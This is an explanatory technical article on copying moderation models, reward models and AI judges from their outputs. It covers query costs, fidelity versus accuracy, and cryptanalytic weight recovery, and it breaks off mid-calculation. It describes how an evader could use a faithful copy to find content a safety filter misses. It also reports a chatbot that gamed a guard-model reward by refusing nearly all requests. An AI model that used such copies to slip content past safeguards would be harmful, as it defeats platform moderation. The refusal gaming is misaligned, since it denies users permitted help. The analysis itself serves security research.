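# Copying reward models and judges: the threat to safety moderation services

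## What moderation models, reward models and judges are, and what it means to copy one

A moderation service receives text, images or the output of an AI model and returns a decision or a score under a content policy, the written rules on what a platform or chatbot allows. The service uses a moderation model, also called a guard model or guardrail model, which is a classifier trained to recognise content that breaks the policy. Anyone with an account can save the service's answers and use them to train a second model that imitates the first. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. It matters for safety because someone with a good imitation of a filter might learn from it what the filter lets through. Whether that happens in practice depends on how much the copying costs, how closely the imitation resembles the original, whether the two make the same errors, and what one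 means by a copy.

### How a moderation service works

An application sends the service a piece of content, such as a user's message, and the model gives it one or more scores. A threshold, or cut-off, turns each score into a yes or no. The application uses the result to decide whether to publish the message, block it or pass it to a human reviewer. A filter is any component that uses such a model to block content or let it through.

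OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a live service that accepts text and images and returns thirteen category scores between 0 and 1, a flag for each category and one overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the service flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. Mozilla.ai's page *openai moderation* describes one way to follow this advice, a wrapper that rejects content when OpenAI flags it or when the highest category score exceeds a threshold the customer chooses. Because either condition is enough, the customer's threshold can only make the filter stricter than OpenAI's flags.

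The final decision can therefore depend on more than the model. In *GLiGuard* (2026), fixed decision rules combine several predictions into a verdict. These predictions include the type of harm and whether the text uses a known trick for getting a chatbot to ignore its rules. An outsider who sees only the verdicts and trains a copy on them copies the combined behavior of the model and the decision rules.

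A filter can screen a chatbot's input or its output. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison the benchmarking firm ran with the chip maker NVIDIA, distinguishes an input guard, which screens the user's prompt before the chatbot receives it, from an output guard, which screens the reply. An output guard is useful because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls these tasks prompt moderation and response moderation, and notes that response moderation involves judging the reply in the context of the prompt. On a platform without a chatbot, the filter screens users' posts before they are published.

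A filter can miss content that breaks the policy, or it can over-block by stopping harmless content. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Artificial Analysis therefore reports both recall (the share of unsafe content that a model catches) and specificity (the share of safe content that it allows). It suggests that a social platform may tolerate a few misses, while a child-safety tool may tolerate none.

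Commercial services often make both errors. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's accuracy on text in each category as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The model scores 0.950 on sexual content but 0.673 on instructions for self-harm and 0.637 on threatening harassment. These scores also depend on how rare each category is in the test data, so they rank the categories only roughly. Still, a copy that always gave the same answers as this service would also be wrong quite often.

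Older moderation models work from a fixed list of harm categories. Newer ones take the policy as part of the input. *Shieldstral* (2026), for example, treats every moderation task as a yes-or-no question, which lets one 3-billion-parameter model apply different policies. The comparisons in *UniGuard* (2026) cover general guard models, one built for the step-by-step records of AI agents, two that check content against a stated policy, and the general-purpose models GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Including general-purpose models shows how little distinction remains between a moderation model and a judge.

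### Reward models and judges

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers use this number to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers train the reward model on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt.

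The paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives the training loss. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r_\theta$ for the reward model's score. For a single comparison the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

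and training minimises its average over all comparisons. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes preferred responses up and rejected ones down until the gaps match how reliably people choose between them.

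The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, and the InstructGPT team had to set one by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. Anyone who wants to use a reward model as a filter has to find a sensible threshold by testing it on data.

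A reward model is itself an imitation of people who do not fully agree. The labellers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on their choices predicted the preferences of labellers in the training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy.

A judge is a language model trained or prompted to score, compare or rank content against stated criteria. *JudgeStealer* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to copy such models, compares prompted judges with reward models. A prompted judge receives its criteria in the prompt, can handle many tasks and may explain its verdict, but its answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and randomness in its output. A reward model outputs only a number and learns its criteria from its training data. Both can score one response, choose between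 two or rank a list.

The same score can be used to filter content, judge responses or train a model. A filter blocks or admits content by comparing its score with a threshold, a judge picks the better of two responses by comparing their scores, and reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward to shape a new model. Qwen3Guard, a moderation model from Alibaba's Qwen team, works as a filter, but the team also used its verdicts to train a small chatbot (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The reward was 1 when Qwen3Guard classified both the chatbot's reasoning and its reply as safe, and 0 otherwise. With the chatbot's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of safe replies, as measured by an unrelated guard model, rose from 64.7% to 100%. But the refusal rate also rose, from 12.9% to 96.6%, because refusing earned the full reward. When the team added a helpfulness score from a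 second reward model and a penalty for refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3% and 98.1% of replies were still safe.

### Accurate copies and faithful copies

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction as copying a model $O$ by someone who can send it inputs and see its answers, but cannot look inside it. With a query budget of $B$ answers, they collect pairs $(x_i, O(x_i))$ and train a new model $C$ to minimise the discrepancy between $C(x_i)$ and $O(x_i)$. The new model is the copy, also called a surrogate or substitute. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models.

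A copy can be good in two quite different ways. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated them. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer, which for moderation means the answer that the policy requires. Fidelity is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, write fidelity as a simple proportion over a reference set of inputs $X_r$:

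$$\mathrm{Fid}(C) = \frac{1}{|X_r|}\sum_{x \in X_r} \mathbb{1}\big[C(x) = O(x)\big].$$

If the original made no mistakes, a copy's fidelity and accuracy would be equal. When the original does make mistakes, a copy that corrects them gains accuracy but loses fidelity. Measuring accuracy requires correct labels, on which people often disagree, whereas measuring fidelity requires only the original's answers.

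These percentages can leave out a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages break the policy. The original blocks 80 of those, misses the other 20 and blocks no harmless messages. Copy A blocks exactly the 100 messages that break the policy. Copy B misses the same 20 messages as the original and also blocks 40 harmless ones.

| | Accuracy | Fidelity to the original | Original's 20 misses repeated |
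|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | – | – |
| Copy A | 100% | 98% | 0 |
| Copy B | 94% | 96% | 20 |

Copy A beats copy B on both measures and would make the better product. But only copy B helps someone find out what the original lets through, because it marks all 20 misses.

The reference set matters as much as the formula. In ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts that Artificial Analysis used as a test, only about 7% of the prompts are toxic. A "copy" that allowed everything would therefore agree with an accurate original on about 93% of these prompts while containing no information about it. Jagielski and colleagues show that the relevant inputs also depend on the attacker's goal. Ordinary inputs matter to an attacker who wants a rough copy, but one preparing an evasion cares about altered inputs, where the original's mistakes matter more.

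When the original returns a score instead of a decision, "the same answer" needs a tolerance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) defines two models as $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a share $\delta$ of the set. This standard works better for moderation scores, which have a fixed scale, than for reward models. A copy of a reward model that scored every response 3 points too high would fail the test, even though it would rank every pair of responses exactly as the original does.

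### Who might want a copy

Jagielski and colleagues trace the two measures to two motives, theft and reconnaissance. A rival company that wants to sell moderation without paying for labelled data aims for accuracy, and would rather not copy the original's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report continuing allegations that some AI developers have built competitive language models by copying other models, though the accused developers dispute particular claims.

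An evader, someone who wants to get forbidden content past the filter, needs a copy with high fidelity, especially on the forbidden content that the original misses. The evader uses the copy to predict how the original will treat content not yet submitted. If the copy has corrected one of the original's misses, it will wrongly predict that the original would catch that content. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes extraction both as a harm in itself and as a possible step towards other attacks, such as constructing inputs that a model misjudges.

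Auditors also have legitimate reasons to want faithful copies. Aïvodji and colleagues describe a common way to explain an opaque system, in which an analyst trains a simple, readable model, such as a decision tree, to agree with the system as closely as possible and then reads off its rules. A regulator could use this method to study how a moderation service treats a dialect or a religious minority. The method is less reliable when the owner supplies the explanation, because a simple model can agree closely with the system overall and still differ on the cases the auditor is studying. Earlier work that Aïvodji and colleagues cite found that a dishonest owner can produce simple models that closely match the real system but look fairer.

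The service's own testers already have the original, so a copy teaches them only what an outsider could make, how much it would cost and how closely it would match. Owners may also want a smaller copy for speed, since a guard model delays every request it screens. Moderation models are already small by the standards of the field, so someone copying a moderation service does not need a frontier laboratory's resources to train the copy. *GLiGuard* has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for the models its developers tested it against.

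### Hard cases

In the strict sense, extraction uses only the original model's answers, not its weights (the numbers inside a trained network that determine its behaviour). Several situations that people loosely call copying do not fit this definition well.

A model with open weights can be copied by downloading it. The Qwen Team, for example, released Qwen3Guard under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may download it. The copy matches the original on every input and requires no queries. A service that runs on such a model cannot keep the model secret, but it may keep its settings secret. Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides whether controversial content counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). That choice alone moves the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 score from 68.8 to 81.3 on a test set of prompts that OpenAI published.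 F1 is a score out of 100 that balances catching unsafe content against avoiding false alarms. There are only two modes, however, so someone copying the service has little to guess.

Leaked weights give the same duplicate without the owner's permission. Querying cannot guarantee an exact duplicate because, as Jagielski and colleagues explain, many different sets of weights behave identically. In a common type of network, one can double everything that flows into a neuron and halve everything that flows out without changing any answer. Queries can at best identify the family of networks that includes the original. Limits on queries don't protect against a leak. Both leaked weights and copies go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that thresholds based on its scores may need adjusting. An outsider's copy would need the same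 upkeep.

A judge may consist of a public model and a secret rubric. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has public weights and takes the policy as part of its instructions, so a service built on it can hide only the text of the policy. An outsider could train a copy on the judge's answers in the usual way, or try to reconstruct the rubric and give it to the same public model. Zhao and colleagues list attempts of the second kind separately, as prompt stealing and prompt reconstruction. They involve no training, so the result is not strictly a copy, but it may serve every purpose of one. Prompted judges are sensitive to wording, so how closely the result matches the original depends on the wording of the reconstructed rubric.

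An independently built classifier for the same policy is not a copy, however often it agrees with the original, because its developers never used the original's answers. Even models trained the same way don't agree completely. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an earlier study in which a copier with all of the original's training data and settings reached a fidelity of at most 93.4%. Moderation models from different developers are much less alike to begin with, because their policies differ. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the guard model WildGuard scores an F1 of 89.4 on a test set with strict labels and 72.1 on OpenAI's more permissive one, while Google's 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scores 70.3 and 82.1. An evader may still find an independent model good enough and so have no need to copy the original.

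Distillation with consent looks innocent but meets the definition of copying. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes HarmBench-Llama, a classifier trained over several rounds on annotations by GPT-4. The Qwen Team labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data by a vote among its own larger models. An extractor follows the same procedure, with the same kind of input-answer pairs and the same kind of loss. Consent determines whether anyone has wronged the owner, but it doesn't affect whether the new model repeats the old one's misses. A vote among several teachers, checked against human labels as in Qwen's case, should make the new model less like any one of them.

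### The threat argument in five premises

The claim that copying weakens safety filters is really a chain of claims, and each can fail without the others.

1. The answers of a moderation service, reward model or judge suffice to train a copy at a cost that the copier can bear.
2. The copy is faithful where it matters, that is, on borderline content and on the original's misses.
3. Policy-breaking inputs that pass the copy pass the original more often than chance.
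4. The copy gives an attacker something that direct queries to the service and public moderation models do not.
5. Filters built on the copied judge share its mistakes.

"Chance" in premise 3 needs a definition. The natural baseline is the original's miss rate on the same kind of content, so that the premise reads

$$P\big(O \text{ passes } x \mid x \text{ breaks the policy},\ C \text{ passes } x\big) \;>\; P\big(O \text{ passes } x \mid x \text{ breaks the policy}\big).$$

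In the invented example above, the right-hand side is 20%, because the original misses 20 of the 100 forbidden messages. The left-hand side is 100% for copy B and undefined for copy A, which passes no forbidden messages. Researchers use the term "transfer" for the tendency of one model to misjudge inputs that another misjudges. Transfer can occur between models that often disagree on other inputs, so premise 3 might hold even for a copy whose overall fidelity is poor. The size of the gap matters more than whether there is one, because a rise from 20% to 21% would make premise 3 true but matter little to an operator.

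Premise 1 is enough for a rival to benefit from a copy, which causes the owner of the original a commercial loss but leaves the filter working as well as before. Harm to safety also requires premises 2 and 3, but these do not establish that copying makes matters worse. An evader who can learn as much by submitting content to the service directly, or by practising on a freely downloadable model, gains nothing from a copy. Any argument for treating extraction as a safety problem, and not only as a question of property, therefore depends mostly on premise 4.

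Premise 5 applies even when no one steals a model. A company that trains several filters on one judge's verdicts, with permission, may give them all the same blind spots. If so, the first four premises become more serious, because whatever an evader learns from a copy of that judge would apply to every filter trained on its verdicts, including filters the evader has never queried.

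## How a model can be copied from its answers, and how many answers it takes

The number of answers needed to train a copy of a model depends on how much each answer reveals and how complicated the model is. If a simple linear filter returns scores, a copier can work out its exact settings from a few dozen answers. No comparable guarantee exists for the neural networks that moderate text today, so anyone copying one has to train the copy and then measure how well it agrees with the original.

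### What one answer reveals

An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, and it reaches that limit only if all the values are equally likely. A yes-or-no decision carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among four severity levels carries at most 2. A score between 0 and 1 with three decimals has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most about 10 bits.

Current services differ widely in how much information they return. OpenAI's moderation service gives thirteen category scores for each message, which could carry up to 130 bits even if rounded to three decimals. The real figure is lower because the categories overlap, so a picture that scores high for graphic violence usually scores high for violence too. Qwen3Guard's label of safe, controversial or unsafe carries at most 1.6 bits, and an operator who passes on only the final decision reduces this to at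 most 1 bit.

Ordinary traffic yields less than these limits, because most of it is harmless and the copier can guess the answer in advance. If a filter blocks a share $p$ of messages, the average decision carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 7%, the share of toxic prompts in the ToxicChat collection, that comes to 0.37 bits. A copier can get more out of each decision by choosing content whose outcome is hard to predict.

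Explanations can give a copier much more information than decisions alone. Aïvodji and colleagues studied counterfactual explanations, in which a service shows a slightly altered version of the input that would have received the opposite decision. For example, a bank's service might show a rejected applicant what income would have secured the loan. Each query then gives the copier two labelled examples close to the boundary between the decisions, one on each side. The collected data also contain as many approvals as refusals, even if one of them is rare in normal use. Some services return several alternatives per input, which helps both applicants and copiers.

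The information in a judge's written reasons is harder to measure. A sentence may run to hundreds of bits, but most of it restates the content being judged. The useful part is the criterion the judge names, because it rules out many policies that would have led to the same verdict. However, the copier can't be sure that the stated reason produced the verdict.

Counting bits also gives a minimum number of answers for a perfect copy. Someone who wants to be certain of picking out the original from $N$ candidate models needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits. At 16 bits each, GLiGuard's 0.3 billion parameters make 4.8 billion bits, which would take at least 4.8 billion yes-or-no answers, or 37 million answers at 130 bits each. This minimum applies only to a copier who starts with no knowledge and wants every weight. Many settings of the weights produce the same answers, and a copier can start from a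 public language model that already has most of a moderation model's knowledge of language.

### A linear filter with two features

Suppose a filter measures two features of a message, $x_1$ and $x_2$, computes

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b,$$

and blocks the message if the result is positive. The copier knows the formula but not the three constants. An input with both features at zero returns −1, so $b = -1$. The input $(1,0)$ returns 1, so $w_1 = 2$, and $(0,1)$ returns 0.5, so $w_2 = 1.5$. After three answers the copier knows the whole filter and can work out that $(1,1)$ would score 2.5 without asking.

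Many services convert such a score into a probability $p$ with the logistic function $\sigma$, which also appears in the training loss for reward models. The copier can undo this by computing $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The three answers would be 0.269, 0.731 and 0.622, and the copier would calculate $w = (1.999, 1.498)$ from them. If the answers were rounded to two decimals, the result would be $(1.989, 1.484)$, which is still close.

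If a filter returns only "block" or "allow", the copier has to search for the boundary. The point $(0,0)$ is allowed and $(0,1)$ is blocked, so the decision changes somewhere between them. Testing the midpoint shows which half contains the change, and each further test halves the remaining interval. Ten answers locate the crossing, which is at 2/3, to within 1/1024 of the segment's length. Another ten locate the crossing between $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, which is at 1/2. Including the three starting points, the copier has used 23 decisions, whereas three scores would have been enough. The two methods use about the same amount of information, since 23 decisions provide at most 23 bits and three 10-bit scores provide at most 30.

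The copier also can't learn the scale of the scores from the decisions, because a filter with weights $(20, 15)$ and $b = -10$ would draw the same boundary. An evader doesn't need the scale, since evasion depends only on which side of the boundary a message falls on.

### Random and chosen queries

The search above works because the copier picks each input after seeing the last answer. Someone who can only watch ordinary traffic needs far more answers. Suppose inputs fall at random on the same unit line, and the copier places the boundary at the lowest blocked point seen so far. The estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $m$ inputs fell within $\varepsilon$ above the true boundary, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Getting within 1/1024 with 95% confidence takes about 3,070 random inputs, compared with ten chosen ones.

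The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose the original is one of $N$ candidate models. A candidate that disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs matches all $m$ random answers with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$, and this falls below $\delta$ once

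$$m \ge \frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With confidence $1-\delta$, any candidate that fits all the answers then has a fidelity of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

This guarantee covers average fidelity on the kind of input the copier sampled. An evader needs a copy that repeats the original's misses, and a copy can meet the guarantee without repeating any of them. In the earlier example, copy A had a fidelity of 98% and repeated none.

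Choosing queries can reduce the number needed from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but only for some families of models. Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle and each filter separates blocked from allowed points with a straight line. For any single point, some line separates it from the other 999. If the original filter blocks one point or none, the copier may have to query nearly all of them to find out which. The star number measures this difficulty. It is the size of the largest set of inputs in which a candidate model can differ from a reference model on any single input while agreeing on all the others. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how auditors can measure bias with few queries, and bases its bounds on a version of the star number that fits this problem. When that version is large, the paper's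 lower bound on chosen queries grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, so choosing them saves little in the worst case.

A filter's misses may well form small, isolated pockets, like the single point on the circle. Chosen queries can trace the edge of a pocket quickly, but only after the copier has found an input inside it. If the pocket contains one in 10,000 of the inputs that the copier would think of trying, finding the first one takes 10,000 attempts on average.

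### Spam filters and prediction services

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many messages a spammer would have to send through a linear spam filter to learn enough to evade it. The spammer sees only whether the filter blocks each message. To make the task easier, the paper assumes that the spammer knows which features the filter uses and starts with one blocked message and one allowed message. If the features are continuous quantities, the spammer can estimate every weight to any chosen precision by running a line search for each feature. The number of messages needed then grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the filter.

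The result is different for features that are either present or absent, such as words in an email. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can affect any decision at all is NP-complete. This means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every filter, and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. The proof builds a spam filter from an old puzzle, which is to decide whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly $t$. The filter uses the numbers as word weights, blocks any message that scores above $t$, and has one more word with weight ½. That extra word can change a decision only if the other words in some message add up to exactly $t$. With weights 3, 5 and 9, it can do so if the threshold is 8, because 3 + 5 = 8, but not if the threshold is 10, because no selection adds up to 10. A copier who could always decide efficiently whether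 a word matters could therefore also solve the puzzle efficiently.

That result concerns complete knowledge of the filter, but Lowd and Meek showed that a spammer with partial knowledge can find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of word changes. They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median number of queries was 119,000 for one filter and 261,000 for the other. With lists of 1,000 words, it was between 9,000 and 25,000. In 16.3% of runs on one filter and 27.6% on the other, the procedure never found a first word that changed a decision. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected that a specialist could succeed with far fewer queries.

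Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied commercial services that returned scores. For a linear model with $d$ features and a logistic output, a copier can recover all the parameters from $d+1$ answers, as in the two-feature example. This number does not depend on how much data the owner collected to train the model. They also compared copying from scores with copying from labels alone, which give the winning category without a score.

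| Original | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two categories | 41 (exact) | 827 (over 99% fidelity) |
| Linear, several categories | 260 (exact) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.2%) |

When the scores were withheld, copying took 20 to 100 times as many queries. Even so, at the $0.0001 per prediction that Amazon charged in 2016, 108,200 labels would have cost only about $11. Concentrating on inputs near the decision boundary reduced the number of queries needed to copy the linear models, but for neural networks it was little better than using random inputs, at least with the query budgets that Tramèr and colleagues tried.

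Tramèr and colleagues also copied models on the live services of Amazon and BigML, using 278 to 4,013 queries per model, and the copies matched the originals on every tested input. They had trained the original models themselves, in their own accounts, on small tables of data such as census records and survey answers. The neural networks in the comparison had at most about 2,200 parameters. The team did not test models that read text. They expected a copier could easily reconstruct simple text features such as word counts, but modern moderation models don't rely on such features.

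### Exact recovery of neural networks

A separate line of research treats a network's weights like the secret key of a cipher and tries to calculate them. Most of this work concerns fully connected ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output therefore forms a surface of flat pieces joined along creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off.

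The network $f(x) = 3\max(2x-1, 0)$ has one input and one neuron. Its output is zero up to $x = 0.5$ and then rises with slope 6. From the position of this crease, the copier can work out where the neuron switches on, and from the change in slope, the product of the two weights, $3 \times 2$. The copier can't recover the 3 and the 2 separately but doesn't need to, because $\max(6x-3, 0)$ is the same function. In larger networks, the copier works out the first layer from its creases, calculates that layer's outputs, and then repeats the method on the second layer.

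*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem back to 1991. The modern work began in 2020 with *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, which recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters from about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 0.00000003. The method needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced that growth to polynomial and applied the improved method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters.

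These methods assumed that the copier knew how many layers and neurons the network had. Shen and colleagues dropped this assumption by guessing the width of each layer, starting from one neuron and counting up. A wrong guess shows up in the calculation. For example, a guess that is three neurons too high produces exactly three extra zeros in the next layer's weights. They conclude that keeping the architecture secret is not a promising protection, though their method requires the network's raw numerical output. Showing only the highest few scores doesn't help much either. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which covers a variant of ReLU, reports that the number of scores shown does not significantly affect how much work the copying takes.

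It is less settled whether the number of queries stays polynomial when the model returns only labels. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claimed that it does. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) disputed this in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. The 2024 method relies on observing each neuron switch between on and off, but some neurons in trained networks are almost always on. In deeper layers, the number of queries needed to observe such a neuron switched off can grow exponentially. If a neuron never switches off, no number of queries will isolate its weights. Ito and colleagues get around this by inferring the combined effect of these neurons from the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same answers as the original as long as those neurons stay on.

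A year later, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), by the same researchers, gave a complete demonstration using only labels. The networks it copied had four or six hidden layers of just 16 neurons each and were trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, so the figure does not directly measure how often the copies would agree on real pictures.

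### Why text classifiers fall outside these results

All the exact methods assume that the copier can submit any list of numbers and change it by tiny steps. A moderation service accepts text, and its model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers that the copier can't set directly. The smallest change the copier can make to a message is one character, which may change those numbers by a large amount. Lowd and Meek found that even a linear filter is hard to learn completely when its features are either present or absent, and text is closer to that case.

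Language models also have a different structure. They are transformers, which combine words through an attention mechanism and typically use smooth functions where the smaller networks have sharp creases. Methods that rely on locating creases don't work on smooth functions. Size is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues judge that recovering all the parameters of a billion-parameter model is still impractical, although some components can be recovered. The largest network in the exact-recovery work above has 1.2 million parameters, and GLiGuard has 250 times as many.

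The general rule for random queries applies to text classifiers, since it assumes nothing about the inside of the model, but the number it gives is too large to be useful. For a model with 4.8 billion bits of weights, 99% fidelity would take some 330 billion answers. The rule also assumes that the copier's training finds a model that fits all the answers, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. Ajarra and Basu cite a 2025 proof by Liu and Moitra that a copier can learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time, given queries about how the model would continue a text. The proof does not establish whether a particular moderation model is close enough to low-rank for the result to apply.

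An attacker can't query a model with every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{94}$ messages of twenty fragments. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the number of queries needed to cover all possible texts grows exponentially with query length, even for the paper's own, more economical method. Yet in the same paper, a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate a commercial model with 175 billion on narrow tasks, scored at most about 3 percentage points lower after seeing only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. It did well because it had already learned in pre-training which texts mean similar things.

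For moderation models, the evidence for premise 1 has to come from experiments that measure how closely copied judges match the originals. The worst-case counts far overstate the number of answers needed by a copier who starts from a good public model and accepts an imperfect copy. Small linear models are so easy to copy that they are a poor guide to moderation models.

### From scores to comparisons

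Reward models and judges often assess several responses to the same prompt, and this gives a copier extra material. If a reward model scores ten responses separately, the copier can compare each score with the nine others and obtain

$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45$$

comparisons at no further cost. Each of these is a ready-made training example for the pairwise loss that developers use to train reward models. They are not 45 independent facts, because anyone who knows that A beats B and B beats C can infer that A beats C. A complete ranking of ten responses contains about 22 bits. A judge that only picks the better of two responses would therefore have to answer at least 22 questions to reveal the ranking that ten scores reveal.

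Coarse scores reduce the number of pairs that can be ranked. If a judge scores the ten responses on a five-point scale, at least five of the 45 pairs must tie, and usually more do.

How much of the original's scoring the copier can recover depends on the form of the answers. If the original returns raw scores, the copier gets the exact score of every response it submits. If the original returns the probability that one response is better than the other, and follows the Bradley–Terry model, the copier can calculate the gap between the two scores as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 0.88 means a gap of about 2 points. The copier can't recover the scores themselves, because adding the same constant to both changes neither the probability nor the training loss. If the original returns only the winner, the copier can learn the order of the scores but not the gaps. Scores of 1, 2 and 5 produce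 the same winners as 1, 8 and 125, or any other scores in the same order.

This doesn't matter for a judge, because a copy that ranks every pair of responses correctly is a perfect copy. It matters a great deal for a filter, because a copier who has only comparisons knows which of two responses is more likely to pass, but can't tell whether both pass or neither does. The copier would also need some of the filter's pass-or-fail decisions, possibly for every prompt, since the offset can vary between prompts.

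The randomness in a prompted judge's answers makes the judge more expensive to copy. If a judge gives its usual verdict on a certain pair 80% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority recovers that verdict with a probability of 89.6%, at three times the price. Randomness also limits how closely a copy can match the judge. A copy that always gave the usual verdict would agree with a fresh answer from the judge 80% of the time, although even the judge would agree with itself only 68% of the time. And if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices, so a reward model trained on such verdicts will get some of them wrong however many the copier collects.

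### The reward inside a trained model

Under certain conditions, a copier may be able to work out the reward from the output probabilities of a chatbot trained with the reward model, without querying the reward model itself.

The starting point is the objective that Liang and colleagues give for this kind of training. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the chatbot gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, usually the chatbot as it was before this stage of training. The developer looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

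$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model and gives more weight to responses with high rewards:

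$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best possible chatbot is therefore $\pi^*$ itself. Taking logarithms in its definition and solving for the reward gives

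$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two responses to the same prompt.

Take $\beta = 0.1$ and two responses. Training raised the probability of response A from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowered that of response B from 0.20 to 0.10. The implied reward of A exceeds that of B by

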